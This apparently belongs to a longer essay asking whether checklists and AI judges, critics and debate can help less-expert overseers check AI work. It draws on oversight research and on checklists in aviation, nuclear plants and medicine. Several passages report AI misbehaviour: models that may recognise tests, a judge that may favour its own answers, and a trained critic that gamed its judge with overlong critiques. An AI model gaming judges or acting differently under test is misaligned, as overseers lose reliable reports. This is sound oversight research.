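Some checklist items don't require the checklist's author to know the fault in advance. A reviewer can ask whether a proposal contradicts itself, or whether a result it predicts really occurs. Gawande gives the example of the rock band Van Halen, whose long technical contract demanded a bowl of M&M's with every brown one removed. If the singer found a brown one, the band checked the entire production, because the promoter had probably not read the contract carefully. Anyone can spot a brown M&M, but the band still needed people who could find the technical faults, and the test would not have worked on a promoter who knew what it was for.

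### Governing something that thinks differently

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Tony Rost extends the argument from individual overseers to institutions. He claims that theories of good government rest on an unstated assumption of "cognitive comparability", meaning that governors and governed think in roughly comparable ways. This comparability lets citizens follow the reasons a government gives, for example, and tell when an official has acted arbitrarily.

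Rost draws six requirements from political theory and AI safety research, and illustrates each with an existing institution.

| Requirement | Institution | What Rost finds |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending | A court let judges consult the secret formula but not let it decide sentences |
| Accountability | Central banks | Legislators can see whether a bank meets its inflation target, question its leaders and replace them |
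| Openness to correction | Roman dictators | A six-month limit worked while others could monitor and punish the dictator |
| Freedom from arbitrary power | European Commission | Governments, parliament and courts can contest its decisions, though critics think too weakly |
| Decisions at the lowest effective level | The EU's "yellow card" | National parliaments can make the Commission reconsider a law, but not withdraw it |
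| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Reforms added safeguards but left much of the old system in place |

He then imagines a superintelligent system with a limited role in government and finds that this arrangement fails four of the six requirements for structural reasons. He thinks better institutional design might fix two of the failures, those of resilience and of keeping decisions at the lowest effective level. Legitimacy and freedom from arbitrary power would need new political theory, because people could neither follow the system's reasons nor effectively contest its decisions.

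His most useful point for checklists is that safeguards can stop being independent. A central bank may explain itself poorly, but legislators can still question its leaders and replace them. But if nobody can evaluate what an institution does, all these safeguards weaken together. Likewise, ten checklist items are not ten separate safeguards if answering each one requires the same missing knowledge.

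Rost anticipates the objection that he has rigged the result by judging a superhuman system with theories made for humans. He replies that his framework produces varied results when applied to existing institutions. That shows it does not fail everything, but it doesn't test his central claim, because none of the cases involves a governed party that thinks in ways its governors cannot follow. Humans run five of the six institutions, and the sixth, COMPAS, is a simple statistical model.

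His companion paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), rates real AI governance arrangements on the same six requirements. The US regulator of AI medical devices falls short on one, and the US system for overseeing sentencing software falls short on three, although the medical devices are more sophisticated. Good institutions can apparently make up for part of a capability gap. Rost made all the ratings himself and acknowledges that he cannot separate the effect of AI capability from that of institutional design.

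Two points in the same paper limit the sceptics' case. A regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how a system works, and nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who built them. Rost thinks, though, that inspectors of AI capabilities have nothing comparable to count, since a test can show that a system has an ability but not that it lacks one.

Laypeople have long depended on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. Rost cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who suggested judging experts by how they argue against rivals, whether other experts agree with them, how accurate they have been and whether they have conflicts of interest. These criteria are close to a checklist for novices. Rost objects that the most advanced AI systems have no community of peers to compare them with, and that their track records come largely from tests they may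 recognise as tests.

### What would count against the sceptics

An experiment could compare how well novices and experts, each with and without the same checklist, judge expert work whose faults the experimenters already know. Sceptics should expect the checklist to help experts more than novices. The clearest evidence against them would be novices with the checklist doing as well as experts without it, which would show that the sceptics are wrong about that kind of work.

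The work would have to contain enough faults that reviewers would score poorly by deferring to the AI. The checklist could not supply the answers, and some of the faults should be new to the checklist's author. If novices improved but still fell short of experts, the checklist would have given them part of the expertise, which may be enough when experts are scarce.

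## The case for having AI carry out the checks while humans set them

Supporters of the third position can accept that a layperson often cannot answer a checklist's items, because they would have a judge model (an AI model that grades another model's output) answer them. People would still write or approve the standard.

Having a judge model carry out the checks changes two of the three quantities in the simple model of how overseers catch faults. A judge model does not get tired or hurried, so follow-through should be close to 1. Item accuracy may also be much higher, because the judge model knows more about the subject. Coverage still depends on whoever wrote the list. The layperson in the sceptics' example answered half of the items correctly and caught 36% of the faults. A judge model that answered 90% correctly and never skipped an item would catch 72% with the same list. But someone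 who cannot answer the items will struggle to tell whether the judge model's accuracy is 90% or 50%.

### Grading against a rubric

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierScience*, describe a set of science problems that OpenAI built to test AI models. For the research part, 45 scientists wrote open-ended problems that should take a specialist at least three to five hours. Each problem has a rubric worth ten points:

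1. The scientist splits a good solution into items and gives each item a number of points. In one plasma physics problem, restricting the analysis to the first two harmonics earns 1 point, and deriving the correct condition for instability earns 1.5.
2. At least two other experts review the problem and the rubric.
3. The judge model, GPT-5, receives the problem, the rubric and an answer to grade.
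4. It works through the items one by one and adds up the points.
5. An answer with at least seven points passes.

The items are meant to be pass-or-fail, though some award half points. Nine models attempted each of the 60 published problems 30 times, producing 16,200 answers, more than most organisations could pay scientists to grade.

OpenAI instructs GPT-5 to follow the rubric even if the rubric seems wrong. This lets humans set the standard, but any mistake in the rubric affects the score. A judge model could apply the rubric as written and separately list any apparent errors in it for an expert to review.

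The pass mark also matters because the score is a sum of points, as in Dawes's formulas. An answer with the wrong condition for instability can still pass with 8.5 points, even if a physicist would consider that error fatal.

Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5's grades did not differ meaningfully from those of human graders, but they give no figures. They acknowledge that the scores depend on the judge model's abilities. GPT-5 was also one of the nine models it graded, and it tied with GPT-5.2 for first place on the research problems, at 25%. The tie does not show that GPT-5 favoured its own answers, and the scientists had discarded or changed problems that OpenAI's models found easy, which counted against those models. Wang and colleagues could easily have checked for favouritism by regrading a sample with another developer's model.

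The evidence is better on how faithfully a judge model applies a rubric. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, built RubricsTree, a set of over 100 yes-or-no items for grading AI systems that answer personal health questions. A physician and eight health researchers and engineers developed the items while reviewing about 4,000 real questions. For each new question, one model selects the relevant items and a judge model answers them.

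Zhang and colleagues compared grades from RubricsTree, and from an existing holistic method that rates each answer as a whole, with those of six experts. Agreement with the experts on overall scores was 0.876 for RubricsTree and 0.291 for the holistic method, where 1 is perfect agreement. On individual criteria, after correcting for chance agreement, the figures were 0.787 and 0.431.

This is a large difference, but the RubricsTree team ran the test itself. Only one of the six experts was a physician, and the six were only "mostly disjoint" from the group that wrote the items. Agreement shows only that the judge model applied the items much as experts would, and a rubric may leave out much of what experts notice.

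In another test, Zhang and colleagues gave the health assistant false data about the user, such as invented blood-pressure readings. RubricsTree marked the resulting answers down at least 97% of the time, while holistic grading did so about half the time. When the researchers withheld the data instead, RubricsTree marked the answers down in 67% to 89% of cases, depending on the type of question, which suggests that missing information is harder to catch than wrong information, even with a checklist.

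The model that selects the items matched the experts' choices about 81% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it may leave out rare items that are critical for safety. If an AI system also decides which checks apply, what gets checked depends on that system as well as on the people who wrote the list.

### Pointing out faults for a person to confirm

A critic model reads a piece of work and points out specific faults, and a person decides whether each one is real. A critic could have flagged that a case Kotchka cited concerned a different legal question, and quoted the paragraph that showed it. He would have needed to understand only that paragraph instead of the whole judgment.

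OpenAI researchers tested AI critiques of summaries in 2022 and of computer code in 2024. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the critiques helped people find flaws in both, but that critics could also invent problems. In the 2022 study, larger models were better critics but their own work was harder to criticise, so critics have to improve at least as fast as the models they check.

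If the work is too hard to judge even with a critique, a person might still be able to judge a critique of the critique. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this with 32 university graduates in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. The graduates answered mathematics and English exam questions on which two AI models, a small and a large version of Qwen2.5, outperformed them. Some answered unaided, some first read two AI answers, and some also read one or two layers of AI critiques. The table shows the results with the larger model.

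| What the person read | Maths: person | Maths: AI's latest layer | English: person | English: AI's latest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 43.8% | – | 34.4% | – |
| Two AI answers | 68.8% | 63.3% | 67.2% | 65.6% |
| Also two critiques of the answers | 70.3% | 61.7% | 64.1% | 65.6% |
| Also two critiques of those critiques | 65.6% | 64.1% | 71.9% | 68.0% |

The AI columns show the deference baseline, the score people would get by always accepting the AI's answer. Across both models, people beat it in 10 of 12 comparisons, by up to 8.6 percentage points. This is encouraging, since people did worse than the AI when they worked alone. But most of their improvement came from simply seeing the AI's answers, and further layers of critique did not reliably help. The percentages imply 64 judgements for each figure, so the smallest gaps in the table are a difference of one answer.

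Wen and colleagues also left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. The experiment therefore could not show whether critiques help when a model makes the same mistake every time, which is when an overseer most needs help.

### Two models argue and a weaker judge decides

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed supervising AI systems through debate. Two equally capable models defend opposing answers to a question, usually over several rounds, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The judge does not have to check every step of a long argument, because each debater has a reason to point out the weakest step in the other's case. The method works only if a false claim is easier to expose than to defend convincingly.

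Early results on debate were mixed. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had debaters argue about a text that the human judges could not see. The judges did better after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, at least when the debaters were skilled humans. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues got good results with AI debaters in a similar set-up. Elasky and colleagues point out that these debates may help mainly because the debaters can quote evidence the judge lacks. Zachary Kenton and colleagues ran debates in 2024 with AI judges and no hidden text, and debate did not consistently do better than having the judges answer directly.

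Later experiments tested people on subjects where they lacked expertise or held firm views. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o. With a single AI adviser, which argued for a randomly assigned side, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. An overseer who hears only one side is easy to mislead. In about half of the 140 sessions where the adviser argued against a participant's correct initial answer, the participant changed their mind.

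*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half began with a false belief about the topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while a single adviser again did not improve it. Combining the votes of several people and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

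Those gains look less impressive next to how well AI models did without debate. Guessing would have been right half the time, and the margin of error around 57.6% is roughly 10 points, since the percentages imply that about 92 people judged the main debates. Carro and colleagues also gave the questions to five commercial AI models, most of them older or smaller than the debaters, and these were right 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate. Someone who just wanted the right answer would have done better to ask one of these models. Debate is worth the trouble only when the overseer has some reason to doubt the direct answer, for example because a model might benefit from misleading people.

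Debate helped AI judges much less. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation based on experiments with programming and logic problems, in which one model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did far less checking when it could read the critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

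A single critique provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. If this also holds for human judges, an organisation could replace a debate with one independent critique, which is cheaper and quicker to read.

Debate may be more useful in training, where a model gets many chances to learn what its judge will accept. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model accepted its solutions. Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer and raised the model's best score from 72.6% to 74.7%. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every time by writing very long critiques, until Kenton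 and colleagues limited their length.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a less adversarial version in which the models work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify.

### Faults that the judge and the judged share

All three mechanisms assume that the checking model will detect the other model's errors. That is doubtful if both learned from similar data. In a test without human judges, Wen and colleagues had a mid-sized Qwen2.5 model assess pairs of answers. It reached the right answer about 56% of the time when one answer was right, but only 1.1% when both were wrong.

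Using a different model helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. If so, people may rely more on AI judges just as those judges become more likely to share the mistakes of the models they judge.

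*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models, where 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated. A standard formula for averaging correlated measurements shows what this does to a panel of n judges with correlation ρ:

equivalent number of independent judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With n = 10 and ρ = 0.21, the panel is worth about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise this above 1 ÷ 0.21, or about 4.8. An overseer who sees ten judge models agree may therefore be much more confident than the evidence justifies.

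Some shared errors may come from the rubric. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of that judge's confident errors, where an error means disagreeing with human raters. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading, disagreement among the raters or conventions that the rubric left unstated. If the cause was unstated conventions, improving the rubric would help more than improving the judge.

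### Where trust in the checker could come from

An overseer who cannot judge the work also cannot directly judge the judge model's verdict on it, and adding another model to check the first leaves the overseer with the same problem for the new model's verdict. Supporters of the third position have three main replies.

One way to check the judge model is to test it on cases whose answers are already known, as Lavinda did with her lab reports. An expert can plant 100 faults in good work and count how many the model catches. If it catches all of them, its true miss rate for faults of that kind is probably below 3%. A layperson can interpret this result without understanding the faults. But the result is little evidence of how well the model catches faults the expert did not think to plant.

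Another option is to use models that are as different as possible. In one of their tests with AI judges, Carro and colleagues gave some panel members true beliefs and others false ones. After discussion, seven-member panels of different models with different assigned personas improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. An organisation can use its known cases to find out which models make different mistakes and build its panel from those. It can also look for signs of shared bias while the panel is in use. *JABER* (2026) describes a method for this. When judges agree, the method keeps two explanations open, that the label is right or that the judges share a bias, and updates both as new judgements come in.

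Human spot checks can catch errors even when AI models make the same mistakes. Suppose a judge model has approved 1,000 outputs, of which 2% are faulty. An expert who checks 50 of them at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one faulty output, and checking 150 raises the chance to over 95%. The sample has to include outputs the judge model was confident about. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies a rule that accepts confident verdicts and escalates the rest. Because confident verdicts were sometimes wrong, the paper advises against letting any automated judge make consequential decisions alone.

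Both known cases and spot checks usually need an expert, but for much less time than checking everything would. Where experts are scarce, this is a strong argument for having AI carry out checks that humans set. The argument is much weaker for work that no human expert can judge.

### What the human still has to judge

How much a less-capable overseer still has to do depends on the mechanism.

| Mechanism | What the overseer still has to judge | When a layperson could do it |
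|---|---|---|
| Rubric grading | Whether the items, points and pass mark are right, and whether the judge model applies them correctly | Seldom for the rubric; for the judge model, if an expert has prepared known cases |
| Critique | Whether each alleged fault is real, and how reassuring it is if the critic finds none | If the critic can point to something plain, such as a missing page or a wrong sum |
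| Debate | Which side is right on the point in dispute | If the dispute comes down to a fact the layperson can look up or a step they can follow |

Rubric grading requires the least effort from the overseer on each piece of work but the most beforehand, because somebody has to get the standard right. Critique and debate don't require a complete list of faults at the start, but the overseer has to make a new judgement each time.

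*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) models this remaining work mathematically. A person questions an AI system over several rounds and carries out a check in each. The reliability of the outcome depends on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these two problems together let a false claim survive each round 40% of the time, and the rounds are independent, the claim survives five rounds about 1% of the time. But if the person misunderstands the subject in the same way each time, it may survive all five nearly 40% of the time. Somebody has to measure these rates before relying on them, and for specialist work that means testing overseers on claims that an expert already knows to be true or false.

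## What checklists did in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals

Pilots, reactor operators and nurses have used written procedures for decades, and investigators and researchers have recorded many of the results. Both optimists and sceptics can find support in these results, because a successful procedure may have made up for skill that its users lacked, or it may have stopped skilled users from forgetting something. Only making up for missing skill would help an overseer who knows less than the AI system, so it matters who used each procedure and what they already knew.

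### Cockpits

Boeing's Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, crashed on a test flight at Wright Field in Ohio in October 1935, killing both pilots. They had forgotten to release the gust locks, which keep the control surfaces from moving in the wind when an aircraft is parked. Test pilots then drew up short lists for takeoff, flight, landing and taxiing. Gawande reports that they went on to fly the bomber 1.8 million miles without further incident, although we can't tell from that record how much the lists helped. The lists covered things that the pilots already knew how to do, just as the two who died had known how to release the gust locks.

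The same mistake killed seven people in 2014, when a Gulfstream business jet tried to take off from Bedford, Massachusetts, with its gust lock engaged. The procedure included a full check of the flight controls, which would have revealed the problem. The aircraft's recorder showed that the crew had not completed that check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs. A trade association then analysed 143,756 business flights and found that crews had done only part of the check before 15.6% of takeoffs and none of it before another 2%.

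For *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (1990), Degani and Wiener rode in the cockpit with 42 crews from one US airline, over 72 flights, without telling them the study's specific purpose. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines. Crews usually set the controls first and then use the checklist to confirm the settings. One pilot reads out an item, and the other looks at the control and answers. The first pilot should look too, so that two people check each setting.

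Some pilots touched the checklist card but left it in its slot and recited the items from memory. Others took the card out at night but did not turn on a light to read it. Pilots often answered as soon as they heard an item, without looking at the control, particularly when they were busy on the approach to landing. Some crews read out several items at once and answered them together. A few pilots seemed to know that this was inadequate, because they looked over the controls again after finishing the list.

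Degani and Wiener give no figures for how often crews did these things, and they flew with only one airline. Still, their observations suggest that familiarity can make a checklist less effective, because a pilot who knows the answers can give them without checking anything. A novice might look at each control more carefully, but would be less likely to notice that a setting was wrong for the conditions.

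Crews seldom need their emergency checklists, and they know that misusing one could turn a malfunction into an accident. According to Degani and Wiener, crews do not always treat routine checklists with the same respect. A checklist for approving an AI system's work many times a day would be much closer to the routine kind. Degani and Wiener also discuss how schedule pressure and airline mergers affect how crews use checklists.

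A Republic Airlines flight in 1983 depended on both kinds of list. During takeoff, a knob came off the jet's autopilot, and the distracted captain called for the climb checklist at an unusual moment. The first officer, new to the aircraft, had to interrupt the checklist to retract the flaps and change radio frequency. He later thought he might have left the pumps for the centre fuel tank switched off. Both engines stopped at 35,000 feet, although the centre tank held enough fuel to finish the flight. The crew followed the emergency checklist and switched on all the fuel pumps, and the engines had restarted by the time the aircraft descended to 12,200 feet. Switching on every pump fixes this fault even if the crew doesn't know why the engines stopped.

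US Airways Flight 1549 had an emergency that its checklist did not fit. In January 2009, geese disabled both engines at about 2,800 feet, shortly after takeoff from New York's LaGuardia Airport. The first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, began the checklist for losing both engines. The checklist's designers had assumed the engines would fail above 20,000 feet, where a crew has time to try several restarts. Skiles had completed roughly a third of it when the plane landed in the Hudson River, about three and a half minutes after hitting the birds.

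The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, had meanwhile started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, well before the checklist called for it. US accident investigators concluded that this improved the outcome because it kept the aircraft's flight-control protections working. Sullenberger also judged that he could not reach a runway. All 155 people on board survived. A novice with the same checklist would probably still have been trying to restart the engines when the aircraft reached the water.

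### Nuclear control rooms

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Another instrument suggested that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

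At the time, operators in an emergency generally had to diagnose the type of accident before they could choose a procedure. If they misdiagnosed it, they would follow the wrong procedure, and if two things had gone wrong at once, there might be no procedure that fitted.

After Three Mile Island, the US nuclear regulator had plants base their emergency procedures on symptoms. Operators now check a few conditions that keep the reactor safe, such as whether the nuclear reaction has stopped, whether the core has enough cooling water and whether its heat has somewhere to go. If a condition is not met, the procedure gives steps to restore it, whatever the cause. With such a procedure, the crew at Three Mile Island could have seen that the cooling water was too close to boiling and kept the emergency cooling on, without knowing about the valve.

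Of the changes described here, this one best supports the optimists' view, because it removed a difficult judgement from the moment when people were most likely to get it wrong. AI oversight may allow something similar. For example, an overseer could stop an AI system whenever it goes outside its permissions, without first working out why. But engineers who understood reactors had to decide which functions matter and which readings indicate that one is failing.

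In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) examined what still depended on the crew. They had up to 11 crews at each of two plants deal with two emergencies in training simulators, and analysed 38 runs. Each crew had four or five trained people, including a supervisor and a technical adviser. One emergency was a leak from the reactor's cooling system into a neighbouring system. The other was a loss of the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor, complicated by a leaking relief valve.

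The researchers chose these emergencies because they would be hard to handle by procedure alone, and crews ran into several kinds of difficulty:

- At one plant, a step told the crew to find and isolate the leak but did not explain how.
- At the other plant, a procedure for this type of leak existed, but the steps did not always lead crews to it.
- Nothing in the procedures for the loss of cooling helped crews identify the leaking relief valve. They had to notice that the reactor's pressure and temperature were changing more than their own actions could explain.
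- Some crews restored the water supply and then returned to an earlier procedure, which told them to undo what they had just done. Following it would have cut off the cooling again.

Most crews coped well. They used diagrams and alarm printouts to find the leaks, and they recognised that some written steps no longer made sense. They also kept working through the procedure while they investigated, which Roth and colleagues describe as one of the hardest parts of the exercise.

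Crews did worse when the procedure explicitly left a decision to them. A caution in the procedure allowed them to start a safety system if conditions in the plant "degraded". Most did not realise they had this choice, and few appeared to weigh it up. Most waited until conditions were bad enough to meet a more definite criterion elsewhere in the procedure. If trained operators overlook an invitation to use their judgement, a layperson is unlikely to make good use of one in a rubric.

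At least one crew in each scenario, and about 10% of crews overall, failed to identify the fault. Roth and colleagues consider three interpretations. The procedures may have had gaps that their writers could fill. Or the gaps may not matter much, because the procedures aim to protect the core, and crews that followed them to the letter would eventually have protected it. The researchers favour the third, that no procedure writer can foresee every combination of faults, so crews will always need to understand what is happening. They admit that their experiment alone cannot settle the matter, and also rely on real incidents and experience in other fields.

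The researchers understate how well their results support the second interpretation. Even the crews that misunderstood the emergency kept the plant safe, and the researchers expected the procedures to lead them eventually to actions that would prevent serious damage to the core. So a procedure can secure the minimum acceptable result for people who have misread the situation, while understanding it gets them to a better result sooner. This finding applies to trained operators who could read the instruments and find the controls, since no novice crews took part.

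The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since run three large experiments in which novices carried out common control-room tasks, and then a fourth with formerly licensed operators in a full simulator. It wanted to learn how researchers could use novices to study work that experts normally do, not whether novices could do that work safely.

### Intensive care and surgery

The Keystone project is probably the most famous success for checklists in medicine. Peter Pronovost, an intensive-care doctor at Johns Hopkins, had written a checklist for central lines, and nurses there used it to stop doctors who skipped a step when inserting one. The steps were to wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, use full sterile coverings, avoid the vein in the groin and remove lines the patient no longer needed. Pronovost and colleagues took the checklist to hospitals across Michigan,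 and in 2006 reported results from 103 intensive-care units. The average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months.

The list made it harder for doctors to skip steps they already accepted, such as washing their hands. None of its five steps explains how to find a vein and put a tube into it, a skill the doctors already had.

The project also gave units carts stocked with the right supplies, taught staff about infections and told each unit how it was doing. In 2009 Pronovost and three colleagues warned against attributing the results to a simple checklist, because so much had depended on changing how staff worked together. The project had no control group, so some of Michigan's improvement might have happened anyway. When English hospitals tried a similar programme, infections fell by about 60%, but they had also been falling in units that had not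 yet joined.

There is more evidence on the surgical checklist, and it is less consistent. In 2009 Alex Haynes, Gawande and colleagues published a study of eight hospitals that had introduced the World Health Organization checklist. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues compared results before and after hospitals in Ontario, Canada, adopted surgical checklists.

| | WHO study | Ontario study |
|---|---|---|
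| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Patients who died | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Patients with complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

Deaths nearly halved in the WHO study but hardly changed in Ontario. Chance alone does not explain the gap, because the Ontario figures are compatible with a reduction of at most about 20% in the odds of death.

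One explanation is that Ontario's surgical teams had less to gain, since a reminder adds little when teams already remember the step. Their patients were already much less likely to die than those in the WHO study, where the fall in deaths was clearest at the hospitals in poorer countries. At that study's eight hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83% after they adopted the checklist.

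Another possible explanation is that many Ontario teams may not really have used the checklist. In the WHO study, local research teams introduced it and trained the staff. Ontario's hospitals adopted it as the province began to require public reports on its use, and they reported using it for nearly every operation. Lucian Leape, a patient safety specialist, argued at the time that full use was much rarer than these reports implied. Shauna Levy and colleagues found such a gap when they watched 142 operations at a children's hospital in Texas. The hospital's records showed 100% compliance with the part of the checklist before the first incision, but no team carried out every item, and the average was 4 of 13.

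Completing the checklist seems to matter. Wilton van Klei and colleagues studied more than 25,000 patients at a Dutch hospital and found that after the hospital introduced the checklist, the odds of death were 56% lower for patients whose teams completed it. The odds did not fall when teams completed only part of it or none. But teams are more likely to skip a checklist in an emergency, when the patient is already in more danger. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but such adjustments are rarely perfect.

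The WHO study may also have overstated the benefit. Its hospitals had chosen to take part, their staff knew researchers were watching, and it had no comparison hospitals operating without the checklist. The best evidence that the checklist itself helps comes from two Norwegian hospitals, where Arvid Haugen and colleagues introduced it to different surgical specialties in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

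The surgical checklist probably prevents complications when teams use it properly, but fewer than the first study suggested. In all of these studies, trained surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses used it in operations they already knew how to perform, so the studies cannot show that a checklist replaces expertise, even if the disagreement about its benefits is settled.

### Health workers with less training

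Many countries don't have enough doctors to see every sick child, so WHO and UNICEF developed a protocol called Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI). A health worker first checks for signs of danger, such as convulsions or being unable to drink. The worker then asks about cough, diarrhoea, fever and ear pain, and checks the child's nutrition. A chart turns the answers into a classification such as "pneumonia" or "cough or cold", which determines whether the worker treats the child or sends them to hospital.

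Assessing sick children with the Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI) guidelines is closer to an overseer's job than flying or surgery is, because much of it consists of judging a case from signs. Researchers can also directly compare people with more and less training who use the same procedure. *How much does quality of child care vary between health workers* (Huicho and colleagues, 2008) did this with surveys of clinics in Brazil, Bangladesh, Tanzania and Uganda. It defined longer training as more than four years of education after secondary school in Brazil and more than three in the other countries. All the workers had taken an IMCI course, and a supervisor re-examined each child to establish the right answer.

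| Country | Measure | Longer training | Shorter training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Children managed correctly | 57.8% | 83.7% |
| Uganda | Children managed correctly | 23.1% | 32.6% |
| Tanzania | Completeness of assessment, where 1 is best | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Bangladesh | All clinical tasks | Much the same | Much the same |

Huicho and colleagues found no significant differences other than those shown here for Brazil, Uganda and Tanzania, and in two countries the less-trained group did better. They concluded that countries could rely on workers with shorter training in places that lack staff. This is the best evidence for the optimists in the record.

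This evidence has several weaknesses, though. The researchers scored workers on how well they followed the protocol, so a doctor who departed from it for a good reason would have lost marks. The Brazilian percentages come from only 43 and 61 children. Nobody assigned workers to clinics at random, so the two groups may have seen different children or worked under different conditions. Groups with equal scores can also both perform poorly, and in Uganda both groups mismanaged about two-thirds of the children or more.

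Workers with shorter training were not laypeople either. *Improving health worker performance* describes the standard IMCI course as lasting 11 days, with at least 30% of the time in clinical sessions, and cites a review in which the full course seemed somewhat more effective than shortened versions. The chart therefore came with supervised practice in recognising the signs it lists. Pariyo, Gouws and colleagues (2005) found in *Improving facility-based care for sick children in Uganda* that workers who had taken the course gave significantly better care than those who had not, but that the quality of care remained low.

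*An Evaluation of the Quality of IMCI Assessments* (Horwood, Vermaak and colleagues, 2009) shows where users of the protocol go wrong. One expert watched 77 South African nurses through 1,357 consultations, and a second expert then examined each child. The nurses had at least three years of nursing training and had taken the IMCI course an average of 32 months earlier. All but one consulted the chart booklet at some point. Yet only 9 asked about the danger signs in every consultation, and only 14 always asked about all four main symptoms. The nurses recognised fewer than half of the severely ill children.

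The nurses tended to fail on fever and cough for different reasons. With fever, they almost never chose the wrong classification. They failed because they did not ask about it, did not go on to classify it, or did not hear about it from the child's carer. In the simple model, the first two are failures of follow-through. With cough, more than half of the failures came from nurses who completed the assessment and got it wrong, so item accuracy was the larger problem. The chart may partly explain the difference, because it had fewer possible classifications for fever than for cough.

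Nurses also tended to classify coughs as milder than they were. They correctly identified 72% of children who had only a cough or cold, but 41% of those with pneumonia. To recognise pneumonia, a nurse has to notice fast breathing or a chest that draws in with each breath. If the nurse misses these signs, the chart leads to the mild classification. A rubric for AI work has the same weakness whenever its items rely on the reviewer to spot a fault, because a reviewer who cannot recognise the fault will record a pass.

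The people closest to laypeople in this record are Malawi's health surveillance assistants, community workers who train for weeks instead of years. Under a similar programme, they correctly referred 55% of children with danger signs and gave antibiotics to 52% of children with suspected pneumonia. A procedure and a little training brought their care roughly up to the standard of Malawi's nearest clinics. That is a large improvement for a village with no clinic, but it would be a poor safeguard if the goal were to catch nearly every serious fault, since almost half of the children with danger signs were not correctly referred.

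Figures from observed consultations may also be too favourable. Another group of community health workers made treatment errors about 16 percentage points less often when observed in a hospital than when unobserved in their villages.

### Births in Uttar Pradesh

A procedure can change what staff do without changing what happens to their patients. *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India* (Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest test of this, the BetterBirth trial. The researchers matched 120 clinics in Uttar Pradesh into similar pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to receive the 28-step WHO childbirth checklist. Coaches visited each clinic that received it about 42 times over eight months to encourage staff to use it. The trial included more than 157,000 women.

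Most of the birth attendants were nurses and auxiliary nurse midwives. They had professional training, but before the trial they skipped many basic steps. The programme supplied paper copies of the checklist and help with using it, but no clinical skills training, medicines or equipment. The trial therefore comes closer than any other here to testing a procedure without added expertise.

| | Clinics with the programme | Other clinics |
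|---|---|---|
| Measured steps performed after 2 months | 73% | 42% |
| Measured steps performed after 12 months | 62% | 44% |
| Births followed by a death or serious harm to the mother | 15.1% | 15.3% |

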